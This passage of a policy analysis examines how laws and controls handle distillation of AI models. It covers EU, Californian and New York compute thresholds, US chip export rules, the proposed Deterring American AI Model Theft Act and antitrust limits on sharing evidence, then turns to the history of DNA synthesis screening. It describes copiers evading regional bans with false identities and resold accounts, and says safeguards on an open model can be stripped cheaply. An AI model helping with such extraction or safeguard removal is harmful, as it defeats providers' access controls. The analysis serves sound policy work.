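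A copier that knows less about its base model can have more duties. If it can't find or estimate the compute used to train the original, and the original isn't a systemic-risk model, the threshold drops to a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Training on 325 billion tokens would exceed that. Few copiers could claim not to know, though, because developers of open models often publish parameter and training token counts, which are enough for a good estimate.

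The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of a model's original training compute to change the model significantly. This is reasonable, but much less compute can also do so. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model made its large gains in mathematics with well under 1% of the compute in a typical base training run. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), in Technology's Legal Edge, also reports that institutions have materially changed an open model's abilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it forward-looking. Because the one-third threshold is only indicative, officials could still decide that a distilled model has changed enough to count as new.

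The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk without relying on a compute threshold. It can do so because of the model's abilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This is the most promising provision for dealing with copies, but somebody has to notice the model first. The developer's extra duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and by then people may have downloaded an open-weight copy thousands of times.

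### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to Rahman, developers above it must meet transparency requirements, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

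SB 53 treats fine-tuning differently from the European guidelines. Developers add the compute from the original training run to the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. On a literal reading, somebody who slightly fine-tuned an open model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to count all of that model's training compute. This would cover small modifications that the one-third rule leaves out, but only for very large base models. The largest open model by training compute that Rahman lists, Llama 3.1-405B, took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model or generate its answers.

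New York's legislature tried to deal with copying directly. The version of the RAISE Act that it first passed, in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as any model produced from one of these by "knowledge distillation" at a compute cost above $5 million. The definition of distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, so it would have included copying done using only text from an API.

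The clause would still have applied to few copiers. Training the base model in the example costs about $6 million, so the copy narrowly qualifies if that cost is counted. A copier that downloaded the base model and spent $11,000 on training would be far below the limit. Either way, the bill put duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, so it would have covered a rich company that distilled a rival's model but not a small one that did so cheaply.

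Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a report in The Paypers. A company with less revenue has neither duty, even if its model learned from a larger developer's model. The same report describes Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, as similar. Large frontier developers in Illinois will also need annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

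The table applies the European, Californian and New York rules to the example, assuming that the copier is a small company.

| Rule | Threshold | The copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Lighter duties |
| EU, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 29% of the threshold | No extra duties unless the Commission designates the model |
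| EU, modified model (downloaded base) | 9.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for the modification | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No duties for the copier |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.9% of the threshold | No duties |
| New York, as first passed | $5 million for a distilled model, $100 million for its developer | About $6 million | Model possibly covered, but no duties |
| New York, as amended | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and $500 million revenue for the main duties | 2.9% of the threshold | None of the main duties |

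### Originals below the threshold

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP also misses some of the models that people want to copy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), recorded how well the company's base models predict text. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

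*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that that figure includes post-training. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more compute for its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic may therefore still be a frontier developer under SB 53 even if many of its models aren't frontier models.

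In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs alone could miss quite capable models. He says reliance on it has already left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can't check that, since most developers keep their training compute secret, but a company would have little reason to invent a claim that supports stricter regulation of itself.

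OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, GPT-5, also falls below California's threshold, as Anthropic models do, if the estimate that its training took about two thirds of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is roughly right. The disclosure also shows a weakness in New York's original distillation clause, which covered a distilled model only if its teacher had been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The clause would not have covered a copy of most of the Claude models released in 2026, however much the copier spent.

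### Whether copying gets around chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow the development of strong Chinese models. Critics can argue that distillation defeats this policy. A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips can buy answers from a model running on American chips, then train its own model on those answers with only a modest cluster. Anthropic responds that large-scale copying also needs advanced chips, so the controls limit both ordinary training and copying.

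Chinese companies had been renting computing power in other countries, where the chips were legal. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export agency, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to keep companies from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions.

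Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. Based on the published speeds of Nvidia's chips, this is about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. The table shows how long various jobs would take on 330 B200s at the pace SK Telecom planned for its training run.

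| Job | FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 26 billion tokens of answers | 5.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 8 hours |
| Training on 325 billion tokens of answers | 6.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4 days |
| Base run in the worked example | 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.5, all training (estimate) | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 13 months |
| GPT-5, all training (estimate) | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 12 years |

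A company could therefore do all its imitation training without coming near the limit. The critics are right about that stage, but Anthropic is right about most of the rest. A developer that had to build a new model the size of GPT-5 on this allowance would give up. The times also leave out experiments and understate how long reinforcement learning takes. Chip controls constrain a company that wants a broad rival to the best models far more than one that wants to add a few skills to a free base model.

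A company might exceed the allowance in total by renting below the limit from several unconnected operators, because the limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked ones that work as a unit. The agency also decides licence applications case by case, so it could approve use above the limit. But several Chinese customers of one data centre may have to share the allowance.

Other parts of the rule deal with diversion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Operators of recommendation systems for online shops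 and social media are exempt, which should help Chinese companies whose main business isn't developing models.

The agency also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The rule had created an export category for AI model weights. Its removal makes little difference to distillation, which doesn't require the weights of the model being copied. But it leaves American export policy even more dependent on controlling hardware, and imitation needs less hardware than any other stage of building a model.

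### The case for following the frontier

Defenders of thresholds can accept all this and still argue that the rules work, because new dangers appear first in the most powerful models. If the law covers those models, their developers must look for dangerous abilities, and society has some months to prepare before cheaper versions arrive. By the time a copy is released half a year later, people already know about the danger it poses.

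In *Part III* of a report on building verification devices into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They doubt that this would stop an international system from governing the most powerful models, which they think will probably be the main danger to international security. However, they also observe that breaking rules on fine-tuning would require tampering with only a few chips, while breaking rules on large-scale development would require tampering with many. Copying is mostly fine-tuning, so it is among the violations that would be hardest to prevent under their system.

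How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the yearly factor is $r$, the number of years until a model needs only a tenth as much compute is

$$t=\frac{\ln 10}{\ln r}$$

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would fall below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about two years, even if nobody copied a model. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, this would take about seven months. Distillation shortens the delay for developers who follow.

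Regulators therefore have to decide whether a threshold is meant to catch the most advanced models or every model that can help someone build a weapon. They should change the first kind of threshold as the leading developers' training changes, but they have to keep lowering the second. European law leans towards the first aim. Under the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the European Commission doesn't regard this as a fixed level. A developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can ask to leave the systemic-risk category by showing that the model isn't among the most advanced, though a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after better models appear.

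Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but its estimated training compute of 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is below the European threshold. Estimates put GPT-5 well above the threshold, along with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If these estimates are right, the threshold no longer separates strong models from weak ones. They are rough, however, and an error of a factor of two would put K2.5 above the threshold.

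The defence works best for a model that reaches a new ability first, and only if the threshold is low enough. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> still covers GPT-5, but one of 10<sup>26</sup> apparently doesn't. The months of warning are useful only if somebody uses them to build defences, which Pilz and colleagues expected to be harder in biology than in software.

### Lower thresholds, capability tests and duties on companies

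Lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, as Anthropic suggests, would bring more original American models under state law but would still miss the copy in the example. Rahman describes a much stricter proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement. It would ban using more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to pre-train a model or more than 10<sup>23</sup> to fine-tune one, and governments would monitor any run larger than 10<sup>22</sup>. The base run in the example would be illegal, but the copying stage, at 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, would fall below the monitoring threshold, so a copier who had downloaded a base model before the ban could carry on.

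Very low limits are also hard to enforce. Rahman simulated developers who split a training run across many small clusters connected by ordinary internet links. Within two years, seven clusters of 16 chips each, with hardware worth about $6.3 million, could match the 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. This is the simulation's prediction, though Rahman checked it against a real distributed training run. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

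Regulators could test what a model can do instead of measuring the computing used to train it. A capability trigger treats an original and an equally dangerous copy alike, which no compute threshold does. It also avoids arguments about synthetic data and parent models. But the right tests are hard to choose. Kimi K3 was much closer to the best American models in general ability than in cyberattacks, so a trigger based on general scores could overstate how dangerous it is. A narrow copy could instead have mediocre general scores and one dangerous skill. Testing also has to come before release if the developer plans to publish the weights, and a developer can't be sure its model needs testing until someone has tested it. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but keeps it partly because developers can easily estimate it before training begins.

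A limit based on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text, would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, because loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. But Kaplan points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. The limit would also miss most distillation, because a developer could greatly improve a base model's skills by training it on a rival's answers during post-training, without changing the loss measured before that stage.

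Placing duties on companies rather than models would remove the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A company that spent enough on AI, or earned enough from it, would have to assess all its strong models, however it made them. American state laws take this approach only partly, because they add a revenue test but keep the compute threshold. A $500 million revenue test alone would easily cover Alibaba, which does much of its business outside AI, but could miss a start-up.

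Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies of this kind log all their computing, including the purpose, model and data for every job. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI research, not to find copies, but the log would include an entry for any training job that used a rival's answers, and an auditor could question it. The compute totals alone wouldn't reveal the copying, because Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could limit the error in a company's figures to about 6%, and the copying stage in the example takes 0.2% as much compute as the base run. An auditor would have to inspect the data itself, because a company could label a rival's answers as ordinary programming examples.

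Duties on companies are most useful against large developers with offices, customers and investors in the countries that regulate them. A small group that downloads a base model, buys answers through a reseller and rents a few hundred chips for a day would escape these duties. The reseller and the provider whose answers it sells are the companies best placed to stop such a group.

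## Access rules and penalties aimed at copying

A provider can put conditions in its contracts, refuse to serve certain countries, check who its customers are, or offer a model only to a few chosen users. Governments can also punish people who get round these controls. By December 2026 the US government had threatened to do this but doesn't appear to have penalised any company for copying.

### Deciding who may buy the answers

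Terms of service are the cheapest control. OpenAI's terms, for example, restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models. Such terms give the provider grounds to close a copier's account or sue, but they don't block the copying itself, because a copier receives the same answers as everyone else. Honest customers may be unsure what the terms allow. A shop that trains a small model on a chatbot's answers to sort its own email probably isn't competing with OpenAI, but a start-up that sells the same model might be.

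Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended this regional ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by entities based in China or another unsupported region. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that copiers get around such bans with false identities and hundreds of burner and resold accounts. The bans make copying less convenient but also harder to detect. Chinese students and programmers who only want to use Claude must also go through resellers, so copiers' traffic is mixed with theirs.

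Identity checks make each new account more expensive. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. If a false identity costs $K$ dollars and yields $n$ exchanges before the provider closes the account, the check adds this much to the cost of each exchange:

$$\frac{K}{n}$$

Identity checks are much more useful to a provider that also closes suspicious accounts quickly. The accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges each. If a false identity costs $100 (an invented figure), an identity check adds about 15 cents per exchange. A 2,000-token answer costs about 8 cents at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, so the copier's bill would almost triple. But at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account produced about 850 exchanges a day. At that rate, an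 account left open for 60 days would produce 51,000 exchanges, and the check would add only a fifth of a cent to each.

Checks on organisations are harder because a company can have genuine documents but a hidden owner, like the shell company that Anthropic linked to MiniMax's resale service. A large, honest business can supply its documents once, but a student without an accepted ID or a journalist who needs to stay anonymous may be unable to use the model.

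Restricted release is the strictest control. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected partners. A copier would have to get the model's answers through one of those partners. The restriction also shuts out most honest users, including small security firms that could have used the model to find flaws in their own software.

The partners gain time to repair their systems before others get a similar tool, in this case perhaps about five months. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The comparison covers only one skill, and the committee doesn't name the developer, but five months is within the range of measured gaps between leaders and followers. Zhipu may have used other models' answers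 to develop its model. If Zhipu never had access to Mythos, restricted release prevented direct copying but didn't keep the ability scarce for long.

### What the White House has ordered

Kratsios's memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, sets out the US government's policy on campaigns to copy AI models. The government promises to tell American AI companies which foreign groups are trying to distil their models and how, to help the companies coordinate their defences, and to develop best practices with them. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign copiers accountable, but the memorandum imposes no penalties. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) made this promise sound more definite than it was.

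*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS, notes that NSTM-4 recognises distillation's legitimate uses, including in developing open-weight models. But the memo criticises NSTM-4 for not saying which legal powers the government would use against copiers, and for ignoring the chips that copiers need to train on a model's answers. The November rule on renting chips abroad has since dealt with part of the complaint about chips.

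In June a second order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form voluntary partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI, including from malicious distillation. The government may share intelligence with these companies, help them vet staff and join them in simulated attacks on their systems. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory, which called the copiers' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Kelley (2026) in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Its recommended defences partly deliver the best practices that NSTM-4 had promised.

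### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Republican congressmen Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill on 15 April that would penalize copying. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later.

The bill, H.R. 8283, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The copier must also have done at least one of the following:

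- got round access controls, such as identity checks or regional bans
- used false or unauthorised credentials
- broken terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train another model

Officials could infer the copier's purpose from circumstantial evidence, such as the number and timing of requests, a focus on particular skills, coordinated accounts, or activity that matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar evidence to attribute a campaign to MiniMax.

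The bill applies only to foreign people and organisations, so it wouldn't cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models. It does cover foreign resellers that knowingly help Chinese or Russian customers get round a provider's location rules. Services that only disguise a user's location for the sake of free expression are exempt.

Once the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to work out who had copied American models and who had supplied the accounts. The original text gave this job to the State Department, but an amendment moved it to the Commerce Department. Three consequences could follow:

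- **A public list.** The government would name those it found to have conducted or directed extraction attacks in the past year.
- **The Entity List.** A committee of officials would vote on whether to add copiers, resellers and their majority-owned affiliates to this export blacklist.
- **Blocking sanctions.** The president could freeze a copier's property in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing with it.

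Read literally, the bill's original text requires a vote on adding companies to the Entity List only if they copied, or helped others copy, after the government finished its first assessment. The vote is due 210 days after the bill becomes law, 30 days after the assessment deadline, so there might be very little to vote on the first time. This may be a drafting error. The Commerce Department can already add companies to the list without this provision, and the blocking sanctions could cover earlier copying campaigns.

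The sanctions are optional, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* considers this a strength because the president could offer to hold off if a company stopped copying and closed its false accounts. But the threat has to be believable, and the article acknowledges that earlier American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft have often been disappointing.

The official cost estimate also suggests a small programme. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the work would require five full-time employees and $35 million up to 2031. The office expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities" and to bring in almost nothing in penalties. Any serious deterrent would therefore have to come from lost trade and frozen assets.

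### Why competitors hesitate to share evidence

A copier blocked by one provider can move to another, as Moonshot reportedly did when it switched to models from Google and Meta. Providers could make this harder by telling each other which accounts, payment details and patterns of requests they have linked to copying. Some of this already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies still shared only limited information on distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

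Agreements between competitors raise antitrust concerns because they can be used to fix prices or shut out rivals. Courts judge many such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably pass this test. But lawyers would have to assess each arrangement separately, which is slow when copiers can open new accounts within hours.

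Cybersecurity had a similar problem. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that legitimate sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress protected such sharing by law. A Just Security article proposes the same two steps for AI. Its author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the agencies for such a statement.

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in the House and Senate, which would create the legal protection. A press release from Rep. George Whitesides' office, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, calls the protection an exemption from the law. A one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, more precisely calls it an "affirmative defense".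 A rival or the government could still sue, and the companies would then have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered AI security risk.

The bill would also let developers agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models. This is a much larger exception, because antitrust law exists to scrutinise agreements like these to hold back products. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. Google and the Law Reform Institute support the bill. The institute's president, Tim Schnabel, also argued for it in August in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026).

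Sharing evidence also makes mistakes more serious. A researcher whom Anthropic wrongly suspects of copying can still use an OpenAI model, unless OpenAI acts on the same suspicion. A rule that lets companies share evidence but requires each to decide for itself whether to close an account would reduce this risk, though it would also give copiers more time. IAPS wants any legal change to protect both competition and customers' privacy.

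Another bill, from October, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. Even a voluntary definition could be influential if companies or later laws adopted it.

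### What was in force by December 2026

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | April | Government policy, with no penalties |
| NSPM-11 | June | In force, but voluntary for companies |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | April | Approved by a House committee, apparently not law |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | July | Introduced, apparently not law |
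| AI Cyber Defense Act (NIST guidance) | October | Proposed, apparently not law |

On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283. The bill's best chance may be as part of the annual defence bill, to which Just Security said Congress might add it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. If H.R. 8283 became law at the end of December, the first assessment would be due in late June 2027.

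The US government does not appear to have put any company on the Entity List for copying, although it has listed or considered listing several companies accused of copying for other reasons. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules, and the government often reviews applications with a presumption of refusal.

Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The case against DeepSeek concerned its support for China's military and intelligence services (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*).

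In November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven firms in Southeast Asia to its Entity List. One was a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic attributes the largest known copying campaign to Alibaba, but the department's stated reason for the listings was the risk that the firms would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department didn't claim in the rule that any diversion had taken place.

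Chinese developers have nevertheless come under pressure, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes to the new chip rule and American companies' efforts to block copying.

### When breaking a contract counts as an attack

Under H.R. 8283, a foreigner carries out a model extraction attack by breaking a provider's ban on training with its outputs, even if they use their real name and pay full price. Suppose a doctoral student in Germany trains a small model on Claude's answers for a thesis, against Anthropic's terms. On a literal reading of the original text, the student is an "entity of concern" whom the government could name on the public list. The bill would not cover an American student who did the same. Officials are very unlikely to pursue such a case, but the student would have to rely on their discretion.

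In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the bill overall but objects to tying federal sanctions to terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid many things that are harmless to national security. A provider could widen the reach of the sanctions by rewriting a paragraph on its website. Maldonado would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic has described but not the German student.

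Maldonado also worries about the evidence behind the public list. The government would probably depend on what AI companies tell it, and a wrongly named organisation might never see the evidence against it. Heavy, repetitive use of a model is normal in safety research, so such circumstantial signs could mislead officials. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each name and explicitly protecting academic research, security testing and open-source development.

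Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* objects to the word "attack" because it confuses a standard technique with its abuse. Some of the coverage supports his objection. Hansen defines distillation itself as a process that uses false accounts, but many companies distil their own models, which requires no false accounts. The Washington Examiner described copiers as "cracking into the United States's networks", although a copier who buys answers through an account doesn't need to break into anything. The wording of H.R. 8283 is more careful and recognises authorised training on a model's outputs as a legitimate research method.

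If officials and company lawyers come to treat distillation as suspect, universities and small firms may avoid lawful uses of it. A large copier that already runs thousands of false accounts is unlikely to stop because of the terminology.

### Who owns an answer

Existing laws don't clearly cover copying, so Congress might need to pass a new one. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so an answer that a model wrote by itself probably has no copyright to infringe. Copyright protects the provider's software, but a copier never receives it.

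Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An answer that a company sells to any paying customer is hardly secret, and the law expressly permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. Providers have a better argument when the copier lied to get an account, because the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way of obtaining a secret, and probably a better one still when the copier extracts reasoning that the provider has encrypted. IAPS suggests amending H.R. 8283 to treat the copiers it identifies as having taken part in significant trade-secret theft, which would make another set of sanctions available. The proposal implies that current law does not clearly treat them that way.

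The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed authorised access under the Act merely by misusing information they were allowed to obtain. The Act is therefore weak against an ordinary customer who breaks the terms of service, though it may work better against someone who opened accounts with stolen identities.

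That leaves contract law. A provider can sue a customer who broke its terms, but those terms generally bind only the people who agreed to them. If a reseller saves its users' conversations and sells them to a developer, as Anthropic says happened with SenseTime, the developer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. An American court judgment could also be hard to enforce against a company in China.

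### What a penalty can't undo

A provider can close an account in minutes, but the copier keeps the answers already collected. In the worked example, training a student model on 26 billion tokens of answers took about five hours on 512 chips. H.R. 8283 allows 210 days before the first Entity List vote. A developer could collect a new model's answers, train on them and publish the result long before that vote.

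Courts and regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A similar order might work against an American company that had copied a rival's model and kept the copy on its own servers. It would have little force against a developer in Hangzhou and none against people who had already downloaded the weights.

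The House committee compares the problem with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but American phone companies kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models are harder to find than equipment because people can download, modify and rename them, then build them into other products without saying where they came from. The House committee says that replacing a model can take months of work, and that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

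Penalties imposed after publication can also hurt the wrong people. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and recommends giving those firms licences or time to switch. IAPS would bar federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, with exceptions for national security and research. This would reduce the government's dependence on such models but leave everyone else's copies in use. Copied capabilities also spread beyond the original copier, because other developers can learn from the copier's published weights and methods without contacting the American provider.

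A penalty can still discourage the next campaign, and should work best against a company such as Alibaba, which has shares traded in New York and a large business abroad. Two of the accused developers provide a rough test because they were already on the Entity List. SenseTime had been listed since 2019 and still, according to Anthropic, bought other people's conversations with Claude. Zhipu had been listed for well over a year when, by Anthropic's count, it held 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days. Neither was listed for copying, so neither had reason to think that stopping would get it off the list. H.R. 8283 would explicitly link listing to copying, but only if the government were willing to use it against companies it has so far avoided listing for diplomatic reasons.

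## How DNA suppliers came to screen orders, and how well screening works

For more than twenty years, companies that make DNA to order have checked what their customers buy, almost always voluntarily. The US government first added independent verification and penalties in November 2026, in a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Even then, the policy will bind only buyers who receive federal money for life-sciences research.

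DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical units called bases, written as the letters A, C, G and T. A researcher types a sequence of letters into a supplier's website and receives the DNA in the post. Most DNA consists of two matching chains, so biologists measure its length in base pairs. They measure single chains, and the related molecule RNA, in nucleotides. Suppliers sell short single chains, called oligos, and double-stranded pieces as long as a gene, which can be thousands of base pairs long. Regulators call DNA and RNA together "nucleic acids".

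### What falling prices did to the cost of checking

A made-to-order gene cost several dollars per base pair in the early 2000s and about one dollar by the end of that decade. In 2026 synthetic DNA costs 7 to 9 cents per base pair in some cases, according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a review of a Senate bill. The older figures are approximate, since quotes vary with the length and difficulty of the sequence, and they don't form a consistent price series. But the fall is so large that a more exact series would show much the same decline.

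Cheap DNA makes a careful check relatively expensive. If a supplier flags a fraction $f$ of its orders, and an expert's review of each one costs $c$, then reviews take up this share of an average order's price $P$:

$$\frac{f\,c}{P}$$

The table applies this to a gene of 1,000 base pairs, assuming a review costs $100 and the supplier flags 5% of orders (both invented figures).

| Period | Price per base pair | Price of the gene | One review, as a share of the price | Reviews averaged over all orders |
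|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | about $5 | $5,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| About 2009 | about $1 | $1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2026 | $0.08 | $80 | 125% | 6% |

Manually reviewing a flagged order was once a minor expense but now costs more than the gene. False alarms have therefore become a commercial problem, and a supplier that skips the checks can undercut one that makes them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by RAND researchers, reports that suppliers already found manual review expensive in 2009. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening had risen markedly as a share of the cost of making oligos, because DNA prices kept falling while experts remained as expensive as before.

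### From poliovirus to a shared protocol

In 2002, Cello, Paul and Wimmer at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built an infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and short DNA strands ordered commercially. It killed human cells in the laboratory and paralysed or killed mice. Virologists weren't very surprised, since others had produced poliovirus from a DNA copy of its genome in 1981, but the Stony Brook team didn't need any live virus to start from. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that the work was meant as a warning that terrorists could do the same.

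Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first suppliers to screen its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tried a program that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that every supplier do this. He also wanted to license synthesis machines and set up a central clearing house that could look for related orders at other companies. Most later policies contain some part of his plan.

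Congress acted quickly on smallpox, making it a crime in December 2004 to make or acquire the virus without authorisation, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law's definition covered any virus with at least 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers feared that an ordinary order could implicate them in a serious felony. This gave them a reason to agree on sensible rules before Congress wrote more of its own.

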